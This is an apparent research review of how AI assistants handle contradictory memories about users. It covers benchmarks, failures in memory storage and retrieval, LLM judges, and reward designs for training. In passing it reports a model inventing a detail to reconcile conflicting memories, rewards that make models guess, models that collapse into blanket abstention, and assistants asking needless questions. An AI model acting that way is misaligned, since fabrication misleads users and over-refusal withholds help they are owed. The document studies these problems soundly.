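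Wang and colleagues tested 11 systems, including AI agents with built-in or added memory. A-Mem did best on contradictions, scoring 50.4%. Supplying the right conversations raised the figure to 68.7%, so the memory systems caused much of the shortfall but not all of it.

The 68.7% combines very different results for two kinds of contradiction. Roughly half the questions concern outside facts, such as a city's official flower, and the rest concern the user. With the right conversations, GPT-5.4 handled 92% of the contradictions about outside facts and about 47% of those about the user. The second figure is calculated from the published percentages, which correspond to 166 of 181 questions about outside facts and 259 of 377 overall, leaving 93 of 196 about the user.

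The form of the request may explain part of this gap. Outside facts come up in plain questions, whereas requests about the user require the model to fill in a form or choose from a list, which encourages it to give an answer. In one case, the model had to fill in a hotel's media-preference card using memories that recorded both that the user unwinds with nature documentaries and that he finds them boring and never chooses them.

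When given the right conversations, GPT-5.4 marked the entry as needing clarification. With MemOS, it left documentaries off the card and marked it as ready to send. With Mem0, it reported no media preferences in memory. Booking a restaurant is more like filling in this card than answering a factual question, so the 47% is probably the better guide to how an assistant would handle a booking.

### Where the contradiction gets lost

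An assistant can fail because its memory system didn't store both sides of a conflict, didn't retrieve both, or retrieved both for a model that then handled them badly. Wang and colleagues separated these failures in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 answers each question from the original conversations. The questions it gets wrong count as failures of the answering model, and the rest go on to the next step.
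2. The memory system processes the whole history, and GPT-5.4 receives everything the system stored from the relevant conversations. The share of questions it still gets right measures storage.
3. The memory system searches its own store in the ordinary way. The share of the remaining questions that GPT-5.4 still gets right measures retrieval.

The table gives the results for contradictions. OpenClaw is an AI agent with its own memory.

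| Memory system | Still right after storage | Still right after retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| OpenClaw | 71.0% | 34.2% |
| Mem0 | 68.7% | 73.6% |
| EverMemOS | 60.6% | 72.0% |
| MemOS | 42.9% | 55.9% |
| MIRIX | 18.9% | 40.8% |

A-Mem and OpenClaw both keep the original conversations as well as their notes, which probably helped them preserve details that a short note would lose. But OpenClaw's search still failed in about two thirds of the cases where its store was good enough, and keeping transcripts doesn't help if the search finds only one of the conflicting memories.

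Storage also lost needed information more often for contradictions than for other memories. Mem0 kept enough information for 94.1% of the questions in which the request shows which of two memories applies, compared with 68.7% of the contradictions. The model needs both memories to handle a contradiction, but it often needs only the matching one when a request names a time or situation.

The percentages are a rough guide at best. With Mem0 as its memory, OpenClaw handled 45.6% of contradictions using ordinary retrieval, but only 19.6% when it received everything stored from the relevant conversations. The second step is meant to measure the most that the stored memories allow, so its score shouldn't be far below that of ordinary retrieval.

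### What stronger instructions change

Before the main test, Wang and colleagues compared two sets of instructions on 141 questions about one simulated user, 36 of them about contradictions. Under the general instructions, the model already had to ask when nothing settled which of the conflicting memories was right. Under the explicit ones, it had to search for incompatible claims about the same thing, and could not assume the newest was right unless the text presented it as an update. It also had to open its reply by saying the matter was unclear if an unresolved conflict affected a decision.

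| Model | Contradictory, general instructions | Contradictory, explicit instructions | Request decides, general instructions | Request decides, explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.3% | 33.3% | 93.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.1% | 41.7% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 80.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

All three models improved on contradictions, although GPT-5.4's gain was only six questions. But GPT-4o mini got worse on questions where the request settled the matter, and its overall score fell from 67.4% to 63.1%. It may have started to detect conflicts where there were none. GPT-5.4 didn't have this problem, so a stronger model may be able to follow a rule about asking without asking too often.

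The main results all come from tests with the explicit instructions. The 50.4% for A-Mem was therefore achieved with a model that had been told in detail how to handle conflicts, and an assistant without such instructions could do worse.

The instructions also rule out a useful response, which is to choose an option that works whichever note is correct. If a conflict affects a recommendation or reservation, the model is told, "do not choose a safer alternative," so it would be disobeying if it booked a restaurant with both good steak and good vegetarian food.

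### The reply with the display card

In one SubtleMemory case, one memory describes the novel *The Fault in Our Stars* as young adult and another as realistic fiction. The assistant is expected to say that the memories conflict. GPT-5.4, using Mem0, replied that the book was a young adult novel and that the user's classroom display card listed its genre as realistic fiction. The judge marked the reply wrong because the model had invented the card to reconcile the memories.

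Inventing a detail in this way is worse than picking one memory, because it makes an open question look settled. For example, an assistant could state that the user had ordered the steak dinner for her flatmate, when nothing in its memory showed that. She would recognise the mistake, but somebody reading a summary of her preferences might not.

This verdict is doubtful, though. The judge received the two facts and the reference answers but not the conversations, so it couldn't check whether either conversation had been about a display card. The benchmark does include such tasks, such as one where a user asks for help with a caption for a city's profile card.

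The contradiction is doubtful too, since a novel can be both young adult, which describes its readers, and realistic fiction, which describes its content. Wang and colleagues had a language model remove such qualifiers to turn compatible facts into contradictions, but this pair seems to have stayed compatible. That is probably uncommon, because when two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 questions without seeing the intended labels, they found that the facts couldn't be reconciled in 93.8% of their judgements on the contradictions.

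### How TANGLE grades a reply

TANGLE's 541 cases concern 40 simulated people, such as a nurse on rotating shifts and a patient in a clinical trial. In 193 cases the right answer depends on an unknown context, in 121 the person's behaviour keeps reversing, and in 227 the sources disagree. Each case gives the model 8 to 11 notes that form the conflict and its background, plus six distractors, which are true notes on the same topic that don't help with the conflict.

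One case concerns Greg, a wildfire firefighter who asks how to handle drinking around his duty roster. According to his notes, he usually drinks moderately on Fridays and Saturdays and abstains from Sunday to Thursday. But he once drank on a Wednesday because he had Thursday off, and once refused on a Friday because he had an equipment check early the next morning. The deciding factor is whether he has to work the next day, which his request doesn't mention.

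Yang and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, for a maximum of 20. The table shows the standards for the lowest and highest scores in cases like Greg's.

| Dimension | A reply scores 0 if it | A reply scores 4 if it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict perception | Gives the same advice for every context | Matches each main context to the preference that goes with it |
| Causal reasoning | Makes no attempt to work out which context applies | Weighs several possible contexts against the evidence |
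| Confidence calibration | Gives one recommendation as if the context were known | Gives conditional advice that covers the main contexts |
| Clarification seeking | Asks nothing | Asks for the missing fact and explains how the answer would change the advice |
| Memory faithfulness | Bases its main advice on invented facts | Makes only claims that the notes support |

Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, separately scored all 2,705 replies from GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges' total scores had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

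Two people also scored 556 records, giving the same score 59.1% of the time and coming within one point of each other 85.8% of the time. Two people choosing scores at random would come within one point 52% of the time. This suggests that people can apply the rubric fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the LLM judges agree with people. SubtleMemory offers better evidence of such agreement, though for simpler right-or-wrong marks. Its judge's verdicts on 225 replies matched human verdicts almost perfectly.

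### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

Even when given all the notes, the best of the five models averaged less than 15 out of 20. The models did best when the answer depended on context, where both judges gave them an average of almost 15. They averaged between 11.5 and 12 when sources disagreed, and between 10 and 11 when behaviour kept reversing.

All five models scored lowest on clarification. They were better at noticing the conflict, explaining it and sticking to the notes than at adjusting their confidence or asking a useful question. Yang and colleagues call this a gap between recognition and action.

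The gap between faithfulness to the notes and the scores for calibration and clarification is widest when a user's behaviour keeps reversing. Replies to those cases averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but only 0.65 to 1.03 for calibration and 0.65 to 0.69 for clarification, depending on the judge. For example, Ethan, a retired accountant, has tried three times to record every expense, giving up after about three weeks, then two weeks, then ten days. Each time he went back to checking his bank balance weekly.

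A model can describe that history accurately and still recommend that Ethan go back to recording every expense. A better reply would ask what makes recording a burden, or suggest a small change he could easily drop.

The test's instructions may have widened the gap. They told each model to respond "naturally as if you know the user well", which doesn't encourage questions. SubtleMemory showed that different instructions can change how the same model handles a contradiction.

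The rubric also scores some good replies too low. An assistant could tell Greg, "If you're on duty tomorrow, skip it. If you're off, a couple of beers fits your usual rule." That covers both possibilities without taking up any of his time, but it scores 0 for clarification because it contains no question. Asking "Are you working tomorrow?" would score 3 for clarification but get few points for perception or reasoning.

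To score 20, a reply has to describe the pattern, discuss its possible causes, give conditional advice, ask a question and explain why the answer matters. That may be more than someone deciding whether to have a beer needs. So the low clarification scores show that the models seldom asked clarifying questions well, but they don't show that every missing question would have helped the user.

### The effect of unrelated notes

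Yang and colleagues repeated 60 cases with zero, two, four and six distractors. As the number rose from zero to six, the average total score fell from 13.26 to 12.63 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and from 13.35 to 12.48 with Opus 4.7. The models still noticed the conflicts almost as well, but their reasoning, calibration and questions worsened more.

The drop was small, at less than one point in 20, but the test used at most six distractors. A real assistant may retrieve a couple of dozen notes about food when booking a restaurant.

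Distractors can also make a poor reply look better. Riley, a retail cashier and student, wants to keep improving at the piano but repeatedly starts the same 30-minute practice routine and drops it. Without distractors, GPT-4o suggested shorter sessions. With them, it made the plan more personal by adding details such as printed fingering guides and pop arrangements. It didn't ask why she kept dropping the routine in either case.

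With the distractors, the total score from GPT-5.4 rose from 8 to 11, while the total from Opus 4.7 fell from 9 to 7. Both judges rated the new details as true to the notes, but Opus 4.7 gave no credit for reasoning or clarification because the reply contained no explanation of the lapses or question about them. Whether a developer using only one of these judges concluded that the distractors had helped could therefore depend on which judge they used.

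### How much of the conflict reaches the model

In a second version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the prepared notes into about 65 conversations per person. A memory system then had to extract the relevant information and supply it to the models in place of the notes. Yang and colleagues checked whether the supplied information still contained the whole conflict.

| Memory system | Whole conflict preserved |
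|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-Mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

When a memory system lost some of the conflicting notes, the rest could still look useful. In one case, a factory supervisor had tried tracking his exercise with a shared app and a log on the fridge before settling on walking alone without tracking. Mem0 gave the model his final preference but none of the earlier attempts, so the model had no sign of a conflict.

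When the model received all the conflicting memories, its perception and reasoning scores were similar across memory systems. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the differences between systems to extraction. But their check looked at what the model received, so it would also count a memory as lost if the system had stored it but failed to retrieve it.

SubtleMemory's results suggest that this distinction matters. A-Mem ranked first there for storing contradictions, but lost more of them during retrieval. The two benchmarks differ too much to tell whether the same thing happened in TANGLE, but a developer who rewrote the extraction step without checking retrieval might fix the wrong part.

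### Why fixed rules fail

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could replace the model's judgement. For each type of conflict, they tried one rule for picking a value: the newest memory when behaviour keeps reversing, the most common preference when context matters, and the claim from the highest-ranking source when sources disagree. They also tried three other policies, which were to always ask, to always give a conditional answer, and to become cautious when the notes contained opposing words.

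The rules that picked a value always picked one, however weak the evidence. Majority vote often had little evidence to use, since the preferences were tied in 28.0% of cases and differed by at most one note in 71.5%. The search for opposing words detected only 18.1% of the conflicts, because people rarely contradict themselves in exactly opposite words.

Rules about which sources to trust can go wrong in either direction. Two bank employees told Amina, who owns a grocery shop, that her account is a business account, but a printed summary from her accountant classes it as personal. Counting sources would favour the employees, but she needs a written statement from the bank.

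In another case, a clinic's record forbids ibuprofen for a child, but her mother says the paediatrician recommended it and suspects that the clinic has mixed up two patients with similar names. The assistant can't safely settle this by always following official records, since this one may belong to another child, or by always following the parent, since that could lead to a dangerous dose. Somebody has to check with the paediatrician before the assistant gives any instruction.

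The fixed rules score poorly partly because of how the test is designed. TANGLE contains only unresolvable conflicts and gives marks for expressing uncertainty and asking questions, so a rule that always picks one value can't do well. The newest-wins rule that fails for Ethan works for a user who has announced a move to Los Angeles.

### Choosing an action before writing the reply

Yang and colleagues propose a more flexible method, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy, or CAAP. It uses the same model twice:

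1. The model reads the notes and the request, writes down what is uncertain and what information is missing, and chooses one of six actions: commit, give a conditional answer, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a reversible trial.
2. The model writes a reply that carries out the action.

In the first step, the model should choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. It is not told which type of conflict it faces.

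Claude Sonnet 5 adapted well to the type of contradiction. It chose a reversible trial in 68% of cases where behaviour kept reversing, a conditional answer in 52% of cases that depended on context, and verification in 74% of cases where sources disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to an answer in 37% of the cases with reversing behaviour and 40% of those with disagreeing sources, even though the evidence didn't settle any of them.

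The gains were also mixed. With CAAP, all three models tested were better at matching their confidence to the evidence. Sonnet 5 also covered more of what mattered to the decision, but Gemini covered less, so its overall result hardly changed. GPT-4o asked better questions and stuck more closely to the notes, but still did worst when behaviour kept reversing. Only GPT-5.4 judged this comparison, so it is unclear whether a second judge would have agreed.

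CAAP's two steps may not have caused these gains. The comparison models had only a brief instruction to respond naturally, whereas models using CAAP were told to look for uncertainty and given a list of possible actions. To test whether making the decision separately helps, researchers would need to give a model the same guidance and list of actions in a single step.

### What a fair test would need

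Like AskStream, TANGLE can't show whether an assistant asks for clarification too often, because it has no resolvable conflicts. SubtleMemory is more useful here. In many of its questions the request makes the answer clear, and for outside facts the answer keys exclude requests for clarification. But those questions concern different memories from the contradictory ones, so a difference in scores could reflect a difference in difficulty.

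A stricter test would use matched pairs. In one version, the September note would say "User has started eating meat again," and the assistant should book a table without asking about her diet. In the other, the note would say "User had a steak dinner on Saturday," and the assistant should ask, hedge, or find a restaurant that suits both notes. The assistant would get credit only if it handled both versions well, as in PairPref's test of whether a preference applies.

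The table shows how three assistants would score on a hypothetical test of 100 such pairs, if the last assistant's successes in the two versions were independent.

| Assistant | Unresolvable cases only | All 200 cases | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always uses the newest memory | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Is right in 80% of each version | 80% | 80% | 64% |

An assistant that always asks the user would score highest on a test containing only unresolvable contradictions. Pairing each of these with a resolvable contradiction would remove that advantage, and the assistant would score no better than one that never asks.

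The marks should also reflect the stakes. TANGLE includes a separate rating of safe, partly safe or unsafe for 62 high-risk cases about medical matters and authorisation, but this rating doesn't affect the total score. Combining pairs with different stakes would show whether an assistant asks more often when a mistake would be more serious.

SubtleMemory and TANGLE both stop after a single reply, so they don't test whether the assistant uses the answer to a question it asks. An assistant can earn full credit for asking Greg about tomorrow and then give him the wrong advice once he answers. A longer test could have a simulated user answer, check what the assistant does next, and repeat the request a week later to see whether it asks again.

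The judges need checking as well. In SubtleMemory, GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations and questions and also produced the main results, so it may have had an advantage on text like its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro filtered the material and judged the replies. When Wang and colleagues gave 282 replies to four judges from different companies, all four agreed on 92.2% of them, which is reassuring for right-or-wrong marks. TANGLE's finer scores need a similar comparison between the LLM judges and people. Each judge should also see the original conversations when deciding whether a reply has invented something.

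Synthetic users are harder to replace. Their histories probably contain far more conflicts than an ordinary user's, and none of these benchmarks measures how many real conflicts are unresolvable. If most can be resolved, an assistant that does well on TANGLE could still annoy people with needless questions. Volunteers who donated their chat histories could tell researchers what a steak dinner had meant and whether they would have wanted the assistant to ask.

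Finally, researchers should test the products that people use, with their normal instructions and current models. Wu and colleagues did this for LongMemEval in August 2024, when people typed short histories into ChatGPT, one session at a time, and then asked 97 questions in new conversations. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when GPT-4o was given the whole history to read. ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the conversations went on. The product has changed substantially since then, but the same procedure, with matched pairs of conflicts, would show whether today's version asks the user when it should.

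## Can assistants be trained to handle contradictions well?

A developer who can score an assistant's replies can also use those scores to train it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

A common version, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model answers "Where does the user live?" eight times, and says Los Angeles five times and Oakland three times. If Los Angeles is right, training makes that answer more likely and Oakland less likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

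Memory makes training harder because a mistake may show up long after the assistant made it. If the assistant fails to note in August that the user has moved to Los Angeles, it may not receive a low reward until October, when it recommends a dentist in Oakland. *Memory-R1* (2025) therefore scores each change to the memory by whether a second model can then answer a question correctly.

Training that rewards only the final answer can still leave bad notes in memory. In an example from *CMI-Mem* (2026), a user believes that a coffee chain's gold level takes 125 stars, then corrects the number to 120. A model rewarded only for its final answers kept the old number and copied it into a second note, while a model also rewarded for each memory action kept the new number.

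### Training a model to keep the current value

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) built a training environment for facts that change. The model reads a series of conversations. After each one, it rewrites a notes file with a fixed maximum length, and it never sees that conversation again. At the end, it answers a question from the notes alone. In one example, the user says "I recently settled in Chicago," then in a later conversation, "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now." Three unrelated conversations follow before the question about where the user lives.

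Patel first checked whether strong models have trouble with this, using 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts and a limit of 300 characters. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly from the full conversations and 77% from its notes. It answered 13 questions correctly only with the conversations and one only with the notes. So it could usually understand an update, but didn't always keep it in its notes. When asked where Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information about her. Its memory contained no contradiction in that case, because the fact was missing.

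In a test of 25 questions with GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 conversations to 48. Enlarging the notes file in proportion to the history didn't clearly help. Accuracy stayed at 28%, though a test this small could miss a moderate benefit.

The training reward is 1 if the final answer contains the current value and 0 if it doesn't. A developer can add a penalty for answers that give an old value, but Patel's reported training run didn't use it. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, trained on invented histories until its average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. The run then stopped because nearly every attempt succeeded, which left no differences to learn from. On the 78 LongMemEval questions, which weren't part of the training, the model's correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%).

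Six more correct answers are weak evidence that the training helped. The totals don't show how many of the original seven the trained model still answered correctly. If it kept all seven and gained six, a change at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it lost one and gained seven, that chance would be about 7%, and if it lost two and gained eight, about 11%.

Those figures also don't account for chance differences between training runs. Patel reports only one run, and a second could produce a better or worse model. The score rose late in training, from 7 to 10 and then to 13, which is consistent with learning, but all three measurements come from that run. Patel calls the result a proof of mechanism and says its statistical significance isn't established. Even if the gain is real, the trained model still gets five out of six questions wrong.

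### Why this reward favours guessing

Supersede's reward suits its own task, where the conversations always reveal the current value. When a conflict can't be resolved, the same reward would favour picking a value over asking the user. Suppose a developer checked users with the two notes about diet and found that 80% were still vegetarian. A model that always answered "vegetarian" would earn 0.8 on average. A model that asked "What kind of food should I look for?" would earn nothing, because the question doesn't contain the right value.

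Even a guess that is right one time in ten earns 0.1 on average, which is more than zero. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of right-or-wrong rewards, which give models an incentive to guess when uncertain.

Supersede's scoring program also gives the same score to some very different replies. It looks for the current value anywhere in the answer, and an optional penalty applies if the same kind of search finds an old value. The table shows how these rules work for a user who has moved from Chicago to Atlanta, with an illustrative penalty of 0.5.

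| Reply | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "You live in Atlanta." | 1 | 1 |
| "You live in Atlanta now. Before that, you lived in Chicago." | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Do you live in Chicago or Atlanta?" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Which city do you live in now?" | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, a reply that accurately flags the contradiction scores no higher than one that just picks a city, and a reply that asks a needless question gets full marks if it happens to name the right city. The penalty halves the flagging reply's reward for mentioning Chicago, even though the reply correctly calls it the old home. To train an assistant to flag contradictions, a developer would need a judge that could tell these replies apart.

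### A reward for all four responses

A model can learn when to ask only if the reward for asking depends on whether the evidence settles the conflict. The table below illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. A right pick earns 1 and a wrong one −2. If the model also flags the conflict, a right pick earns 0.8 and a wrong one −0.8, because the user has more to read but may catch a mistake. The model always picks correctly when the conflict is resolvable and half the time when it isn't.

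| Response | Average reward, resolvable | Average reward, unresolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Flag | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hedge | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ask | −0.3 | 0.8 |

A model that can tell the two kinds of conflict apart earns most by picking in the resolvable cases and asking in the unresolvable ones. Small changes to the settings can remove that distinction:

- **Rewarding only right answers.** If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, picking earns 0.5 on unresolvable cases and asking earns nothing. The model never asks.
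- **Rewarding every question.** Suppose a question earns 0.8 whether or not it is needed, and the model picks correctly in only 90% of resolvable cases. Picking then earns 0.7 on those cases (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2), so the model always asks.
- **Training on one kind of conflict.** If all the training cases are resolvable, as in Supersede, the model has no reason to learn to ask. If none are, as in TANGLE, it has no reason to learn when to stop asking.

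The mix of cases also matters if the model can't tell resolvable conflicts from unresolvable ones, because it then has to use one response for all of them. With the rewards in the table, picking is best when 10% of the conflicts are unresolvable, and asking is best when 90% are. When half are, flagging is best, with an average reward of 0.4. A model that could tell them apart would earn 0.9.

One table also can't suit every request, because the penalty for a wrong pick should grow with the cost of a mistake.

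### When training ends in silence

Experiments on abstention show that a reasonable reward can still lead a model to behave in an extreme way. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards for factual questions. The model soon almost stopped abstaining when it was rewarded only for right answers. It kept abstaining on some questions when the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this three-way reward makes abstaining the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

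But *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-way rewards can also push a model into abstaining on everything. This happens because training compares attempts at the same question. If a question is too hard, every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, so abstaining always does better than the average. Many questions are too hard early in training, and the model may learn from them to abstain on easier ones too. Once it abstains in every attempt, all the rewards are equal and learning stops, even on questions it could have answered. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes this collapse as permanent once the model has stopped trying to answer.

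A model learning to ask about memory conflicts could also learn to ask too often if most of its early picks are wrong. During training, a developer would need to check how often it asks about conflicts it could resolve itself, as well as its average reward.

### Learning confidence instead of the decision

Another option is to train the model only for accuracy and let a separate program decide when to withhold an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, using three open-weight models and three sets of factual questions. Their program estimated how likely each answer was to be right and withheld the answer if the estimate fell below a threshold.

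When both methods answered the same share of questions, the threshold method's error rate was slightly lower than TruthRL's, by 1.5 percentage points on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The larger practical benefit is that a developer can change the threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how often it answered.

The model can also learn to state its own confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for calibration to the reward for a right answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at a similar formula, which takes 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one and subtracts the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. This rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. For example, a model that is right 60%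 of the time averages 0.20 (0.6 − 0.4) if it states 100% confidence, but 0.36 (0.6 − 0.24) if it states 60%.

If the calibration penalty were three times as large, a model that honestly stated 60% confidence would earn −0.12. It could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0. For this reason, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that correctness must carry more weight than calibration.

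With a well-calibrated probability, software could use the earlier comparison of the downsides to decide, for each request, whether the model should pick a memory or ask the user. But these methods were trained on questions with known answers, and their calibration may not carry over to conflicting memories.

### Practising on simulated users

Other projects train models to ask clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a reward table much like the illustration above. Their model received a reward for the quality of its final answer. If the question was ambiguous, it also gained 0.3 for asking for clarification and lost 0.3 for failing to ask. If the question was clear, it lost 0.3 for asking and got no bonus for answering directly. GPT-4o played the user and was given the user's intended meaning.

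Training also included a second reward for useful questions. A fixed copy of the model estimated the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward was higher if the reply raised that probability. In one example, a user asks about a company's tax losses without naming a year. If the model asks for "more context", the user just repeats the request, but if it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year and the model finds the right figure.

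The table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-7B asked on a test of 1,952 questions about financial documents.

| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that always requires a question | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% |
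| Without the reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the reward for useful questions | 76.3% | 16.7% |

The full method clearly learned to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it would still make many needless requests for clarification. Only 16% of the questions in this data set are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would request clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. An assistant whose memory conflicts were mostly resolvable would have the same problem.

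*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trains the model less directly. If a request lacks necessary information, answering immediately fails and earns little reward, so the model learns to ask. It still earns a reward for answering clear requests immediately. *SpeakRL* (2025) also uses rewards to teach a model when and what to ask. *InfoPO* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for gaining information could encourage broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?", because a long reply can change the model's next step without supplying the missing fact.

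Simulated users also tend to be unusually helpful. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made them less helpful by replacing sentences in their replies with "[inaudible]", each with a probability of up to 40%. On booking tasks, a prompt that warned about incomplete replies made the agent ask five times as often after a missing sentence. Success hardly changed, rising by 1.9 points for an untrained model and falling by 1.2 for a trained one. Asking a single question at the right point helped much more than asking every time something was missing.

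Standard training with these less helpful users didn't reliably improve results either. Bao and colleagues got better results when the agent wrote down what the task needed and what was still missing, and was trained by comparing attempts that had reached the same point. The success rate of a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 72.0% to 76.8%. But elsewhere in the study, three runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points, so the gain could partly be luck.

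There is little evidence from real users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that UserRL, an earlier project that trained assistants with simulated users, included a preliminary study with only five people.

These projects used ambiguous questions or missing details, and none trained a model to ask a user about contradictory memories. The closest work on contradictions uses documents. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained models on retrieved passages that disagree with each other or with what the model learned earlier, and rewarded verifiably correct answers. *ERA* (2026) trains models to abstain when their own knowledge is insufficient or contradicts reliable evidence. Neither method involves a user who can clarify what she meant.

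### Learning when to use a memory

Training can also address the earlier decision of whether a memory should influence the reply at all. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a separate memory agent that watches its work and either sends a short reminder or stays silent. In one customer-service case, a user claimed Gold status with an airline, but the records showed they were an ordinary member. The assistant paid compensation based on the claim when it worked alone, but when the memory agent was present, it reminded the assistant to rely on the records.

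That memory agent was Claude Opus 4.6 working from a prompt. The researchers also trained the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, first on example sessions and then with reinforcement learning. Before training, its reminders slightly lowered the average reward, from 0.709 with no memory agent to 0.693. After training, the reward was 0.734. On a separate set of 85 command-line tasks, the trained version raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

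It is also uncertain whether silence helps. On the customer-service tests, 61.2% of tasks succeeded when Opus could stay silent, compared with 61.5% when it had to send a reminder at every step.

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to judge each retrieved memory against the current situation, then adapt or reject it. The model completed 85.2% of simulated household tasks, compared with 76.4% for reinforcement learning without a memory and 52.0% for a version trained with Mem0. The memories were lessons from earlier tasks, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a changed fact about a user, such as a new diet.

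A rule for withholding doubtful memories can become too cautious. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) presents one for coding agents, which often retrieve a fix for an error that looks similar but has a different cause. The rule can use a memory, withhold it or ask for feedback. Using a harmful memory loses 4 points, while a verified success earns 2 and correctly withholding a memory earns 0.5. If those were the only outcomes, using a memory would be worthwhile only if its chance of being right were above about 69%.

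In a replay of past cases, the rule used no harmful memories and succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for ordinary retrieval. But in a separate test of 56 cases, it withheld the memory every time, wrongly in 24 of them. These tests didn't involve a language model, and they used fixed labels instead of real feedback.

A complaint about one memory may also be a reason to distrust others. Suppose the assistant suggests a dentist in Oakland and the user objects. If she has moved, the notes about her gym and commute are probably outdated too. If the software merely recorded the wrong city, they may be fine. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, built a program that chooses between these interpretations:

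1. When feedback arrives, it compares how well the assistant did with the memory and without it.
2. One rule looks only at the latest result for the fact in question. Another combines the 32 most recent results across all facts.
3. The program normally follows the rule for the single fact. It switches to the store-wide rule if that would have done better over the last eight results.

In all 30 test settings, the program did better than the stronger of the two fixed rules. On requests where the two rules disagreed, its median lead was 7.3 percentage points. Across all requests in the main tests, it led by only about two points. Late feedback could make the program do worse than a fixed rule. With 16 facts and feedback 96 requests late, it did 24.4 points worse than the better rule, though a variant that relied more on store-wide results avoided this.

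Kang and colleagues removed dates from the test material so that the model couldn't tell which facts were old. The program can only use a memory or withhold it. A personal assistant could ask "Have you moved?" and learn in one turn what the program has to infer from a series of complaints.

### Training, prompting or repairing the store

A prompt is the easiest change to try, but SubtleMemory's explicit instructions and the CAAP prompt from Yang and colleagues both helped some models more than others. Li, Wu and Meng's results suggest that training can add a skill that a small model doesn't get from a prompt, but their method has been tried only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The gain for a leading commercial model could be much smaller.

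Repairing the memory store can make a model's answers much more accurate without any change to the model. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 892 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A store with a policy for what to retain and a store that kept everything returned the same top result for every test question. Yet when the results carried no dates, two models' accuracy differed by 29.5 and 65.6 points between the stores, so putting the right fact first isn't enough if old versions of it follow.

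Supersede also reports a larger gain from better access to the evidence than from training. GPT-5.4 gained 15 points from reading the original conversations, while a much smaller model gained fewer than eight from training. The models and scoring methods differ, so these results don't show which approach works better. But a developer whose memory system discards the conversations would do well to keep them, or use a method such as Reddy and Challaram's list of candidates, before paying for training.

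Another option is to check the reply before the user sees it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes an audit that lists the assumptions in a draft, marks each one valid, stale or unknown, and assesses whether it matters to the answer. If an assumption matters but is marked unknown, it would be natural for the assistant to ask the user about it. The audit can be added without retraining the model.

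If nobody recorded the information that would resolve a conflict, neither a cleaner store nor an audit can supply it. The assistant still has to choose between hedging and asking, and training could improve that choice. The main obstacle is getting labeled data. Li, Wu and Meng needed a label showing whether each question was ambiguous, and training on memory conflicts would need similar labels. The matched pairs and donated chat histories suggested for testing could provide them.
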